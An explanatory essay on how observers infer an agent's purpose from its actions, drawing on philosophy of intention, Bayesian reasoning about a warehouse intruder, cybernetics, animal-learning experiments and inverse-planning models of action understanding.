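# Inferring intent from a plan that fits its goal

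## What it means to read a purpose from a plan

People infer what others are trying to do largely from their actions. When actions are well suited to producing some result, an onlooker tends to conclude that somebody wanted that result, knew how to get it and set out to get it. Detectives and historians reason this way, as do researchers who watch animals or infants and, more recently, engineers who review what an AI agent did with the access they gave it. The conclusion is often right, but it combines several inferences, and any one of them can be wrong even if the others are right.

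A warehouse has eight doors, each with its own alarm. One night, the alarm on one door is off for servicing, and an intruder comes in by that door. He walks past shelves of electronics, picks up a crate of documents and leaves.

It is natural to think that he knew about the alarm and came for the documents. That thought answers four questions in one breath:

- Did he have a goal at all, or did he stumble in and leave with something he happened to pick up?
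- If he had a goal, was it to get the documents, or was it something else that taking them would also serve?
- How able and well informed was he? He may have seen the servicing schedule, or he may have been lucky.
- Did the events happen as reported? The whole story might rest on one guard's memory and a door log with a wrong clock.

An observer can be confident about one of these and uncertain about the rest. If a reliable log records the door opening at ten past two, the observer still doesn't know the man's reasons, and someone who had the schedule could have wanted anything in the building.

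### Goals, intentions and their neighbours

A goal is the state of affairs that an agent directs its actions towards, such as the crate being in the intruder's van. An intention is a goal that the agent has settled on pursuing, which makes it more than a wish. In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Bratman (1984) points out that he can want both to play basketball and to finish his paper today, knowing that he can't do both, without being irrational. It would be irrational for him to intend both. People use intentions to coordinate what they do over time and with each other, so their intentions, unlike their desires, need to be consistent with one another and with what they believe about the world.

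An agent usually intends to achieve what he aims at, but Bratman describes a case in which someone aims at a target without intending to hit it. A man plays two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. He knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both. Either hit earns a reward and neither is likely, so it is sensible to try for both. He hits the first target through skill, and seems to have hit it intentionally. Yet if he intended to hit that target, he must equally have intended to hit the other, and he would then have had two intentions that he knew could not both succeed. Bratman concludes that doing something intentionally requires intending something, but not necessarily that very thing. An observer who watched only one hand would wrongly infer that the player intended to hit that target.

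A person can intend something without liking it, because intention covers the means as well as the end. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, uses the example of a visit to the dentist, which he wants only as a way to cure his toothache. Likewise, an intruder who crouches for an hour in a freezing loading bay intends to be there, even if he doesn't enjoy it.

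Bratman notes that "plan" can refer to the mental state of having a plan or to an abstract structure that might describe the states of many different people. The sequence "silent door, past the electronics, crate, out" is a plan in the abstract sense, and anyone can write it down after the fact. The observer wants to find out whether the intruder ever had it in mind. Even if he did, it was probably incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) summarises Bratman's theory as saying that plans are typically partial and agents fill them in as circumstances change. So an intruder who improvises at the shelves may still have come with a plan.

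A motive is whatever moves the agent to adopt the goal, and it need not lie in the future. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) treats motive as a wider notion than intention and includes backward-looking motives such as revenge ("I killed him because he killed my brother") and general ones such as friendship. The intruder might take the crate to get back at a firm that sacked him, or to help a friend whom the firm is suing, and his intention to take it would be the same. Revenge is especially hard for an observer to identify. In Duff's example, a man set fire to a hotel to take revenge on its owner. Given the grievance, setting the fire was itself the revenge, so no further step would reveal the motive.

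A foreseen side effect is a result the agent expects to cause but isn't aiming for. The intruder, for example, may know that the night guard will lose his job. Duff offers a "test of failure": would the action have failed if the expected effect had not occurred? He imagines a teacher who gives a student the failing grade her essay deserves, knowing it will hurt her and rather liking the idea. If the student turns out not to mind and the teacher still counts the grading as a success, then hurting her was a side effect, though a welcome one. Duff applies the test to Mrs Hyam, who set fire to another woman's house to frighten her into leaving town. The action would have failed if nobody had been frightened, but not if nobody had died, so on Duff's account she foresaw death as likely but did not intend it.

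The test defines the distinction well, but it is less useful to an outside observer trying to apply that distinction, because the result depends on how the agent would have regarded an outcome that never happened.

### Fit, success and efficiency

Means-end fit is how well a set of actions serves a given goal in the agent's circumstances, compared with the other actions open to the agent. A plan's fit depends on the goal. Coming in by the silent door fits the goal of stealing something unnoticed, but it is a very poor fit for the goal of getting arrested to spend the night in a warm cell.

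A plan can fit its goal and still fail. If the technician finishes early and switches the alarm back on at midnight, and the police find the intruder in the aisle, his plan was still as good as before. English burglary law allows for such failure. As Duff explains, a trespasser who enters intending to commit one of several further offences is already guilty of burglary, even if someone stops him before he commits any of them. A poor plan can also succeed by luck. If a man runs at the nearest door and happens to find its alarm off, an observer who looks only at the outcome will credit him with foresight he didn't have.

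Fit is different from efficiency, which is how little time or effort the agent spends on the result. Smashing the front window is probably the quickest way into the warehouse, but it is a bad way in for anyone who also wants to get out again. In his account of acting for a reason, Duff says that, on a first pass, a person acts as he does because he wants a result if two things are true: he would not have acted that way without that desire and the belief that the action might satisfy it, and he would have done something else if he had thought it would work *much* more efficiently. The "much" matters because people stick with a method that is good enough when a slightly better one is available, so a small inefficiency is weak evidence against a proposed goal.

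A large inefficiency needs an explanation. Duff describes a gunman who fires at his victim from 200 yards although he would be more likely to hit her from closer in. He does this because he wants to kill her *and* get away, and the long shot is a sensible way to do both. Duff can stipulate the gunman's reasons because he is analysing what intention is. An observer who doesn't know the reasons, and who adds another goal every time an action looks clumsy, can make any sequence of actions look well planned for something.

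Inferring a purpose from a plan also requires comparing the plan with its alternatives, which is easy to overlook. If the warehouse had only one door, using it would serve the thief's goal, but observers would learn nothing from it, because every other intruder would have used it too. With eight doors, seven of them alarmed, his choice of door starts to be informative.

An observer also has to consider the agent's beliefs, because an agent chooses among the options it thinks it has. Imagine that the intruder misread the schedule and came on Thursday for a servicing visit that took place on Tuesday. His choice of door was excellent given what he believed, even though the facts gave no reason for it. Duff's examples support this. A man can intend to shoot someone with an unloaded gun if he thinks it is loaded, but a man who is sure that a target is out of range cannot intend to hit it, even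 if his shot does. To infer a purpose from a plan, then, an observer needs to judge how well the plan fits the purpose given the agent's beliefs, which are part of what the observer is trying to discover. In practice, observers tend to start from the facts and then ask whether the agent could have known them.

### One action, many descriptions

Anscombe's best-known point on this subject is that an action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. Holton's *Anscombe II* quotes an example from her book in which a man sawing a plank is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. These are four true descriptions of one action, and the man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith.

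Anscombe sorts the descriptions by whether the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. In that sense, "Why are you sawing Smith's plank?" does not apply to a man who can truthfully reply that he didn't know he was. Anscombe adds that the reply proves nothing by itself, since it may be a lie. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life, includes her text among its extracts.

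The descriptions that pass the test often form a series. Anscombe imagines a man who knows that someone has contaminated the source of a house's water, because that person told him. He moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill the house's water supply, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. Each later description gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes. He is also making the pump click out a rhythm, but that description, though equally true, doesn't belong in the series.

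Anscombe then changes the case so that the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. She holds that this answer falls outside the range by which she defines intentional action, and then asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a pumper who keeps going after he learns of the poison poisons the household intentionally, although he did not intend the harm. The disagreement is mostly over the word "intentional", which people stretch to cover foreseen harm because they want to hold the man responsible. If an intention is a goal that the agent has settled on, and if the man is telling the truth, he did not intend to poison anyone, though doing it knowingly may be bad enough.

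The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) recounts another of Anscombe's images, in which a shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and lists what goes in. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper should change the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective should change the list. Someone inferring a purpose has a list like the detective's and wants to know what is on the shopper's. Even a flawless detective's list would include anything the shopper picked up by mistake and omit anything the shop had run out of.

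In a passage that Holton quotes, Anscombe says that what a man actually does is the first thing to consider in an enquiry into intention, not the last. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, objects that, as an argument about what intentions *are*, this confuses how we find out about a thing with what the thing depends on. We learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, but electrons don't depend on the blips. The objection seems fair, but observers can still infer intentions from conduct, just as they can treat blips as good evidence of electrons.

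In the warehouse case, the detective's list includes "he came in by the one door whose alarm was off," which is true whether or not the intruder knew the alarm was off. If he didn't know, he no more intended to use a silent door than the other man intended to saw Smith's plank. So before treating the choice of door as part of a plan, the detective needs to ask how likely it is that the intruder knew.

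### How strongly the door points to knowledge

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to answer. In its odds form it reads:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Write I for "the intruder was informed about the servicing", U for "he was uninformed", and E for "he came in by the silent door on the night it was silent". Then, with P(E | I) standing for the probability of E if I is true:

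P(I | E) / P(U | E) = P(I) / P(U) × P(E | I) / P(E | U)

Suppose the alarm is off at one of eight doors on one night in 30. An uninformed intruder who is equally likely to pick any night and any door chooses the right combination with probability 1/30 × 1/8 = 1/240. An informed intruder nearly always uses what he knows, so we can assign him a probability of 0.9, which allows for illness or a change of mind. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ (1/240) = 216.

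That is strong evidence, but to calculate the probability that he was informed, we also need to know how common informed intruders are. Suppose 1 in 100 is informed, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 216 gives odds of 216 to 99, or about 2.2 to 1, which is a probability of 216 / (216 + 99), or about 69%.

Suppose there are 24,000 intruders, of whom 240 are informed about the alarm and 23,760 are not. Of the informed, 216 come in by the silent door on the right night. Of the uninformed, 99 do so by luck. That makes 315 people who did exactly what this intruder did, and 99 of them, or 31%, knew nothing about the alarm. The chance that he was uninformed is therefore 31%, even though an uninformed intruder had only a 1 in 240 chance of doing what he did.

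The probability depends heavily on both the share of intruders who are informed and the likelihood ratio. If only 1 intruder in 1,000 is informed, the same evidence brings the probability to about 18%; if 1 in 10 is, it comes to 96%. If the silent door is on the dark side of the building, and half of all uninformed intruders would choose it anyway, their chance of choosing that combination of door and night rises to 1/60. The ratio then falls to 54, and with 1 in 100 informed the probability drops to about 35%. Habits and preferences like this are rival explanations, meaning that they account for the same actions without the proposed intention. The ratio of 216 holds only against the rival explanation that the intruder picked at random, and only if the log has the right door and the right night.

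The calculation supports the claim that the intruder knew about the alarm, but it doesn't yet support any claim about what he wanted. An informed intruder would use the silent door with probability 0.9 whether he wanted the documents or the electronics. The likelihood ratio between the two goals is therefore 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so his choice of door leaves their odds unchanged, however sure we become that he knew about the alarm. To favour one goal over the other, we need something that an intruder after the documents would do differently from one after the electronics. The earliest candidate in the story is his walk past the electronics.

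## Telling purpose from accident, habit and selection

An observer can infer the intruder's goal from his walk past the electronics only if the intruder had a goal. He might be a drunk former night porter who followed his old round out of habit and picked up the sort of crate he used to carry. So the observer first has to ask whether the actions had a goal at all. Psychologists and philosophers have mostly studied this question in animals and machines, which can't answer Anscombe's "Why?".

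### Fixed ends and varying means

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), proposed a test of purpose that people still use, which is whether something finds another route when the direct one is blocked. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never travel round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if somebody builds a wall between them, he soon climbs it or finds a way round. James draws the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog rising through water. When an upturned jar blocks the way, the bubbles lodge inside it, while the frog explores, swims back down and escapes under the rim.

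James says that iron filings drawn to a magnet follow a fixed path, and whether they reach it depends on accident, while Romeo has a fixed end, Juliet, and can change his path to her indefinitely. James takes the pursuit of future ends, and the choice of means to them, as the "mark and criterion of the presence of mentality".

This test needs an obstacle. Before the card goes in, the filings' path fits their supposed goal of reaching the magnet as well as Romeo's path fits his, so an observer who sees either travel in a straight line learns almost nothing about whether there is a goal. Similarly, an intruder who walks unhindered to a crate gives less evidence of intending to reach it than one who finds the aisle blocked and goes round by the loading bay to reach it from the other side.

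James also reports an experiment that complicates the test. A headless frog will use its right foot to wipe acid off its right knee. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use its left foot instead. The physiologist Pflüger and the writer Lewes argued that this couldn't be mere machinery, because a trigger that fires the right barrel of a shotgun doesn't fire the left one when the right is empty. James declines to say whether they had considered everything relevant, and he grants that growth, digestion and much else in living things may be useful without any intelligence behind them.

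Like Romeo at the wall, the headless frog tries another means when the first fails. So either a spinal cord has purposes, or varying the means is weaker evidence of purpose than it looks. The second seems more likely, because a reflex that keeps firing until the irritation stops, and spreads to the other leg if it doesn't, would produce the same switch.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Ernest Nagel split James's idea into two properties. A process has *plasticity* if it can reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points. It has *persistence* if the system makes up for disturbances that would otherwise push it off course. A marble in a bowl seems to have both, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns when nudged. Nagel excluded such cases by requiring that the disturbance and the correction be able to vary independently. The marble doesn't meet this requirement,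 because the force that returns it depends directly on how far it is from the bottom. But when the water level in the blood rises, the kidneys could in principle do anything, and they in fact correct it.

Persistence and plasticity are evidence that a process is directed at something, but this falls well short of evidence that an agent has settled on a goal. The body regulates the water in the blood, for example, without anyone intending it.

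### The torpedo and the clock

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to define purpose in a way that applies equally to animals and machines. They call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the behaving object reaches "a definite correlation in time ..." with something else. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

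On their account, a clock isn't purposeful, although somebody designed it for a purpose, because its movement doesn't head towards any particular final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful. The difference is that the torpedo uses negative feedback, which means that the gap between its position and the target's controls what it does next. If the target ship turns, the torpedo turns too.

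Two of their examples show how the obstacle test can miss a real goal. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the movement once it has begun. If the frog jumps, the snake misses, and an observer who saw only the strike would class the snake with the filings. The other example is a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in controlling movement. When he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. His goal is clear but his movements serve it badly, so a poor fit isn't good evidence that an agent had no goal.

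Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objects that Rosenblueth and colleagues' definitions are too broad. They count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so, Taylor points out, a perfectly still object would be behaving whenever things moved around it. They also leave "correlation" undefined. In its ordinary sense, Taylor says, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, and it is hard to think of two things that don't. A falling roof tile, for example, ends up in a definite spatial relationship with the pavement. Taylor also doubts that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

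Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Feedback answers part of the complaint, because the falling tile won't change course if somebody moves the pavement. It doesn't help when the goal object is missing. The philosopher Israel Scheffler later gave the example of a cat that crouches by a mousehole with no mouse in it. The cat is surely waiting for a mouse, yet no signal can reach it from a mouse that isn't there. The same is true of an intruder who searches the shelves for a crate that left the building last week. In both cases the behaviour depends on what the agent takes to be there, so a definition that mentions only objects and signals can't explain it.

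### Where else fit comes from

Chance is the easiest alternative to purpose to rule out, because repetition is usually enough. An uninformed intruder with a 1 in 240 chance of picking the right door on the right night has a 1 in 57,600 chance of doing it twice, if the two attempts are independent. Repetition doesn't rule out habit or selection, because both can produce a good fit repeatedly.

Natural selection is the most important alternative to intent. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, describes it as the differential reproduction of genes and gene combinations, a mechanistic process that accounts for the end-directed structures and processes in living things. A moth that settles on bark of its own colour is well hidden, but it needs no idea of hiding. It settles there because birds overlooked its ancestors when they did the same. Ayala thinks that explanations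 in terms of ends are indispensable in biology, so it remains correct to say that the moth's colour is for concealment, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the moth, or anyone else, had concealment in mind.

Habit does something similar within a single life. Actions that have worked become frequent, and may continue after the agent has stopped caring about the result. James notes that actions people first direct consciously, such as buttoning a coat or playing the piano, can become so automatic that people do them while thinking about something else. The night porter's route would have been sensible when he worked there, and still is, but he may have had no aim in following it on the night in question.

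An agent can also copy a plan without understanding it. Suppose the intruder knows nothing about alarms and uses the silent door because a friend who once broke in that way described his route. A copied plan tends to include steps that served no purpose, or served one only on the earlier occasion. If the friend stopped by the third pillar to tie his shoelace and the intruder stops there too, the observer has evidence that the route was copied.

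The purpose may also belong to somebody else. A clock is suited to telling the time because a clockmaker had that purpose. A person's actions can also partly serve someone else's purpose. A courier told to enter by door six at two o'clock and bring out crate fourteen has his own goal, which is to get paid, but whoever hired him is the one who wants the documents and knows about the alarm. An observer can correctly infer from the plan that someone knew about the alarm, but would be wrong to conclude that it was the courier.

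### Paley's watch

The most famous inference from fit to purpose is the English clergyman William Paley's argument that nature must have a designer. Paley wrote in 1802 that someone who finds a watch on a heath would conclude that it had a maker, because its parts work together to tell the time. *The design argument*, a set of university course notes, quotes his claim that "every indication of contrivance, every manifestation of design" in the watch is also found in nature, to a greater degree.

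The philosopher of science Elliott Sober restated this as an argument about likelihoods. Write F for the features of the human eye, D for "an intelligent designer made it" and C for "it came about by chance". The argument says that F is far more probable under D than under C, so that the likelihood ratio

P(F | D) / P(F | C)

is very large. This has the same form as the comparison between the informed and uninformed intruders. Natural selection is a third hypothesis, and a proper comparison would include it, but Sober's objection is to the top half of the ratio and would apply even if nobody had thought of selection.

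The objection is that D doesn't say how probable F is. A designer might have wanted a different sort of eye, or no eyes, or might have lacked the skill to make this one. To get a number we need to consider each combination *a* of aims and abilities that the designer might have had, and add up the results:

P(F | D) = Σ P(*a* | D) × P(F | *a*, D)

Suppose, for illustration, that chance would produce F one time in a billion. If the designer was equally likely to have wanted any of a million kinds of eye, and could make any of them, P(F | D) is one in a million and the ratio is 1,000 to 1 in favour of design. If there were a trillion kinds, the ratio would be 1 to 1,000, and the same eye would be evidence for chance. Nobody has any basis for choosing between a million and a trillion.

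Sober requires evidence about the designer's aims and abilities that doesn't come from the eye itself or from assuming that the eye was designed. Without this requirement, someone could argue that the designer wanted this kind of eye because it is the kind we have, which makes P(F | D) equal to 1. A defender of chance could also make P(F | C) equal to 1, by supposing that the chance process was one that happened to lead to exactly this eye. For the watch we have plenty of independent evidence, because we know that there are people who want to tell the time and can cut gears.

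*Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* objects that Sober's restriction is too strict and would also rule out clearly valid everyday reasoning. On this view, the design argument is testable after all, and it fails because it conflicts with the evidence and unifies it poorly.

In the warehouse example, the inference depends on an assumption about the intruder's aims. Earlier we gave an informed intruder a probability of 0.9 of using the silent door, assuming that he wanted to get in quietly. If half of all informed intruders wanted to be arrested and spend the night in a warm cell, and so avoided the silent door, the probability would be 0.45 and the likelihood ratio would fall from 216 to 108. But we have independent grounds for the assumption, because we know from other cases that burglars rarely want to be caught.

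A harder case is a stranger kneeling on a beach beside 300 pebbles laid out in a neat spiral. Nobody had any reason to expect him to want a spiral, but it would be absurd to doubt that someone made it on purpose. *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* seems right, at least, that we don't need prior evidence for the particular aim, because we already know a lot about the kind of agent. People take up pointless projects, they like regular shapes and they can move pebbles. A person may be unlikely to make a spiral on a given morning, but the waves are vastly less likely to make one. Paley can't give the same reply, because we have no comparable experience of makers of eyes.

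Sober's objection does apply to anyone who reasons about other people the way Paley reasoned. If the intruder takes a crate of old invoices and the detective decides he must have come for them, the perfect match between aim and result is no evidence for that aim, because the detective chose the aim to fit the result.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the *physical stance* when we predict from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, as when we predict where a ball will land. We take the *design stance* when we assume that it will do what it is designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. We take the *intentional stance* when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will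 act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance really does have beliefs and desires.

The obvious complaint is that attributing beliefs and desires in this way is too easy. Dennett himself gave the example of a lectern. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, make a similar complaint. They argue that if people freely use beliefs and desires to explain why sunflowers turn to the light, as well as what cats and dogs do, then scientists must be able to specify when such explanations are *not* acceptable.

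Dennett replied that we could already predict the lectern would stay put, so describing it as an agent adds nothing. A thermostat is a slightly better candidate, but treating it as a device for keeping a room at a set temperature still tells us everything we want to know, including what it will do when it breaks. Describing a person as an agent does add something. A physicist who could track every particle in the intruder's body might predict each movement of his legs, but would miss that the different routes he could take all lead to the crate.

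This reply seems to work better for lecterns than for moths. Assuming that a moth wants to avoid birds may well be the quickest way to predict correctly that it will settle where they won't see it, and such predictions will stay correct in any wood like the one where the moth's ancestors lived. Dennett can accept that, since he thinks there is no further fact about what the moth "really" wants, but Heyes and Dickinson can't, because they are asking about the psychological processes in the individual animal. They point out that evolution will make behaviour look rational in natural situations even when it involves no beliefs or desires, so the only way to tell whether it does involve them is to put the animal in a situation where the usual connections no longer hold.

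Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, observes that we can tell what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. A dog that runs to the door when a car pulls up may want its owner and think he is outside, or may dislike strangers and think one is coming. An experimenter who wants to show that an action rests on a belief and a desire therefore needs evidence of both.

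### Taking away the value of the goal

In 1990 Heyes and Dickinson proposed that an intentional explanation of an animal's action is justified only if experiments show that the action comes from both a belief that it brings about some result and a desire for that result. If it does, changing either the belief or the desire should change the action.

The best-known test changes what the animal wants. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used a procedure called *outcome devaluation* on rats. The rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever, lets the rat eat pellets, and makes it ill with an injection of lithium chloride, so that it comes to reject the pellets. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it produces no food, so the rat cannot learn at this stage that pressing now leads to something unpleasant.

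A rat that presses the lever because it wants the pellets, and believes that pressing gets them, should press less once eating them has been followed by illness, whereas a rat whose pressing is triggered by the sight of the lever should carry on as before, since the illness hasn't changed the link between seeing the lever and pressing it. To make sure that illness didn't just put rats off everything, Adams and Dickinson gave each rat two kinds of pellet, one earned by pressing and one free. Rats that became ill after eating the earned kind pressed less than those that became ill after eating the free kind.

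Adams then varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets before the devaluation pressed less afterwards, as the goal account predicts. But rats that had earned 500 showed no such drop, even though they would no longer eat the pellets.

Until the pellets lost their value, an observer could not have told from the pressing which rats were acting for the sake of the pellets. Both groups were doing what a hungry rat should do to get food, so the means fit the end in every cage. It isn't clear how far the effect of long training carries over to people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had tried five times to produce habits in human volunteers through extended training and had failed each time.

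Even in rats, behavior that doesn't change when the animal's needs change may still be goal-directed. Heyes and Dickinson describe an experimenter who makes hungry rats thirsty instead, expecting them to want sugar solution more than before. The rats' pressing doesn't change, and the experimenter mistakenly concludes that it was never goal-directed. Dickinson and Dawson had found that rats do adjust to the shift from hunger to thirst, but only if they have already consumed the sugar solution and the food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, a rat apparently doesn't know what the solution is worth to a thirsty animal, so changing its needs doesn't change its desires.

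The other half of the test concerns belief. The standard method is an *omission schedule*, in which performing the action cancels the reward. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and had started pecking at the signal. The experimenters then made any peck at the signal cancel the food. The pigeon pecked, got no food and gradually stopped. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

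Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had suggested that an animal in this position might reasonably keep believing that its action works if food still turns up often enough. They had in mind an experiment with chicks that kept approaching a food bowl even though this was the wrong way to reach it. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this doesn't fit the pigeon's behavior, because the pigeon starts pecking again *because* holding back has just succeeded. That makes sense if a signal for food simply draws pecks, but not if the pigeon pecks in order to get food. The same disposition would look like a sensible plan in a natural setting, where pecking at things that go with food doesn't make the food disappear.

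Allen and Bekoff objected more generally that no single experiment can settle whether an animal has a given belief, because a defender can always adjust some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and say they never claimed otherwise. Their practical worry is that people find explanations by belief and desire so natural that no result will ever count against such an explanation unless somebody names the conditions that would.

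### The digger wasp

The story of the digger wasp has probably done more than any experiment to persuade people that behaviour can fit a goal well without being guided by intent. A female of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in for what looks like a prudent check, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. In the popular version, she repeats this for as long as the person keeps moving the cricket. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of mindless behaviour.

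Fred Keijzer, a philosopher, went back to the sources in 2013 and found that they don't support such a neat moral. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who first described the repetition in 1879, moved one wasp's cricket about 40 times with the same result. But when he tried it on wasps from another colony, they took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Later studies, the last from 1985, also gave mixed results. Endless repetition happens, but it isn't the rule, and writers kept retelling the story without the contrary results.

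The main fault is that so much rests on one change to one situation. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, says of attributing beliefs and desires to animals that "one-shot deals are uninterpretable". He says we need to see how the animal responds across a whole class of situations. The same applies to denying that an animal has beliefs and desires. Even the repeated inspection might be sensible, since a cricket that has moved could mean that another animal is nearby. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to vary more than the cricket's position.

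### Seeing purpose too readily

Most judgements about purpose don't involve an experiment. Someone watches an action, or reads a report of it, and gets the impression that it was deliberate. That impression is weaker evidence if people often get it from things that weren't deliberate.

In a classic 1944 demonstration, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short animated film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around near a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes. Asked to write down what happened, all but one of the students described the shapes as living things, usually people, who chased, hid and fought. But the students weren't obviously mistaken. They presumably didn't believe that triangles have feelings, and Heider and Simmel had in fact planned the movements to look this way. In that respect the film is more like Paley's watch than like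 leaves moving in the wind.

In a 2008 study, Evelyn Rosset gave people sentences describing things that are usually accidents but could be deliberate, such as someone breaking a window, and asked whether the person had done it on purpose. People who had to answer quickly said "on purpose" more often than people who had more time. Rosset concluded that we start by assuming that actions are intentional, and that it takes extra effort to judge that one was an accident.

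If she is right, a hurried impression of purpose is weaker evidence than a considered one. Suppose, using invented figures, that observers call 95% of deliberate acts deliberate and, with time to think, also call 10% of accidents deliberate. A verdict of "deliberate" then has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. If haste raises the 10% to 30%, the ratio drops to about 3.2, so the bias wouldn't have to be large to matter.

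Later work has left the bias in some doubt. Laurent Bègue and colleagues found in 2010 that men who had drunk alcohol were more likely to see ambiguous acts as deliberate, as one would expect if recognising an accident takes effort. But Jamie Hughes and colleagues reported in 2012 that people were no more likely to infer intention than its absence.

Brent Strickland and colleagues offered a different interpretation in 2014. In Rosset's sentences, the person whose intentions are in question is always the grammatical subject. Strickland and colleagues also asked about people named as objects. Under time pressure, their participants judged subjects to have acted intentionally more often, as Rosset would predict, but objects less often. Some of what seems to be a general readiness to see purpose may therefore come from the grammar of the sentence. "The intruder opened the silent door" suggests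 to a reader that he meant to, while "door six opened at ten past two" doesn't, even if the same line in the log is the only evidence for both.

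## Working backwards from actions to a goal

If the intruder did come for something, it was presumably not the electronics, because he would have stopped at them instead of walking past.

Cognitive scientists call a formal version of this reasoning *inverse planning*. Planning starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and works out which goal would have led a planner to choose them. It has four steps:

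1. List the goals the agent might have.
2. For each goal, work out what a planner with that goal would do in the agent's situation.
3. Score the agent's actual actions by how probable they would be if it had that goal.
4. Combine the scores with how probable each goal was beforehand, using Bayes' rule.

The second step relies on the rationality assumption, the premise that an agent tends to choose actions that serve its goals, given its beliefs. Without it, the detective would have no reason to expect a man who wants electronics to stop at them rather than walk past. But the assumption has to allow for mistakes. If the detective assumed that intruders always take the best route, a single step away from a goal would rule that goal out completely.

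### Putting a price on a wrong turn

The usual compromise is to treat an action as less probable the more it costs compared with the best one available. For a whole series of actions, the rule looks like this:

**P(actions | goal) = exp(−β × excess cost) / Z**

Here exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The excess cost is the cost of the agent's actions so far, plus the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from its current state, minus the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from the start. Z is a normalising term that makes the probabilities of everything the agent might have done add up to 1.

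Suppose a single aisle runs from the silent door, with the electronics 3 units along it and the documents 8 units along, where a unit is ten paces. A camera shows the intruder 5 units along. If he wants the documents, he has 3 units to go, for a total of 8. That is the shortest possible walk, so his excess cost is 0. If he wants the electronics, he must go back 2 units, for a total of 7. The shortest walk would have been 3, so his excess cost is 4.

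The parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. When β is 0, costs make no difference and the agent chooses at random. When β is very large, the agent almost always picks the best action. If β is 1 and Z is the same for both goals, the walk favours the documents by exp(4), about 55 to 1. If β is 0.25, it favours them by exp(1), only about 2.7 to 1. An observer who thinks the intruder was alert should therefore learn much more from the walk than one who thinks he was drunk. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of cost, because the two are multiplied together. Someone who measured the aisle in single paces would need a β one-tenth as large to describe the same man.

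The fourth step applies the prior probabilities. Suppose burglars in general want electronics 20 times as often as documents. With β at 1, the odds after the walk are 55 to 20 in favour of the documents, a probability of about 73%. With β at 0.25, the odds are 2.7 to 20, a probability of about 12%, so the detective should still bet on the electronics.

The detective may well not know which β applies. If he thinks 1 and 0.25 are equally likely, and the normalising terms are all equal, he should average the probability of the walk under each. For a man who wants the electronics, the average of exp(−4) and exp(−1) is about 0.19, against 1 for a man who wants the documents. The ratio is about 5 to 1, much closer to the careless man's ratio than to the careful man's. A wrong turn is therefore much weaker evidence against a goal when there is a real possibility that the agent is careless than when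 he is known to be careful.

Treating the normalising terms as equal isn't always safe. If there were ten equally short routes to the documents, a man who wanted them would have only about a one in ten chance of taking the route the camera recorded. With a single short route to the electronics and a β of 1, the ratio would fall from 55 to about 5.5.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, apply the rule to one move at a time. Their model gives each available move a probability that depends on its expected cost, including the cost of the moves that must follow. If the agent expects to finish by the lowest-cost route from wherever it ends up, the excess costs of the separate moves add up to the excess cost of the whole path. Scoring each move then gives the same result as scoring the whole path, apart from the normalising terms.

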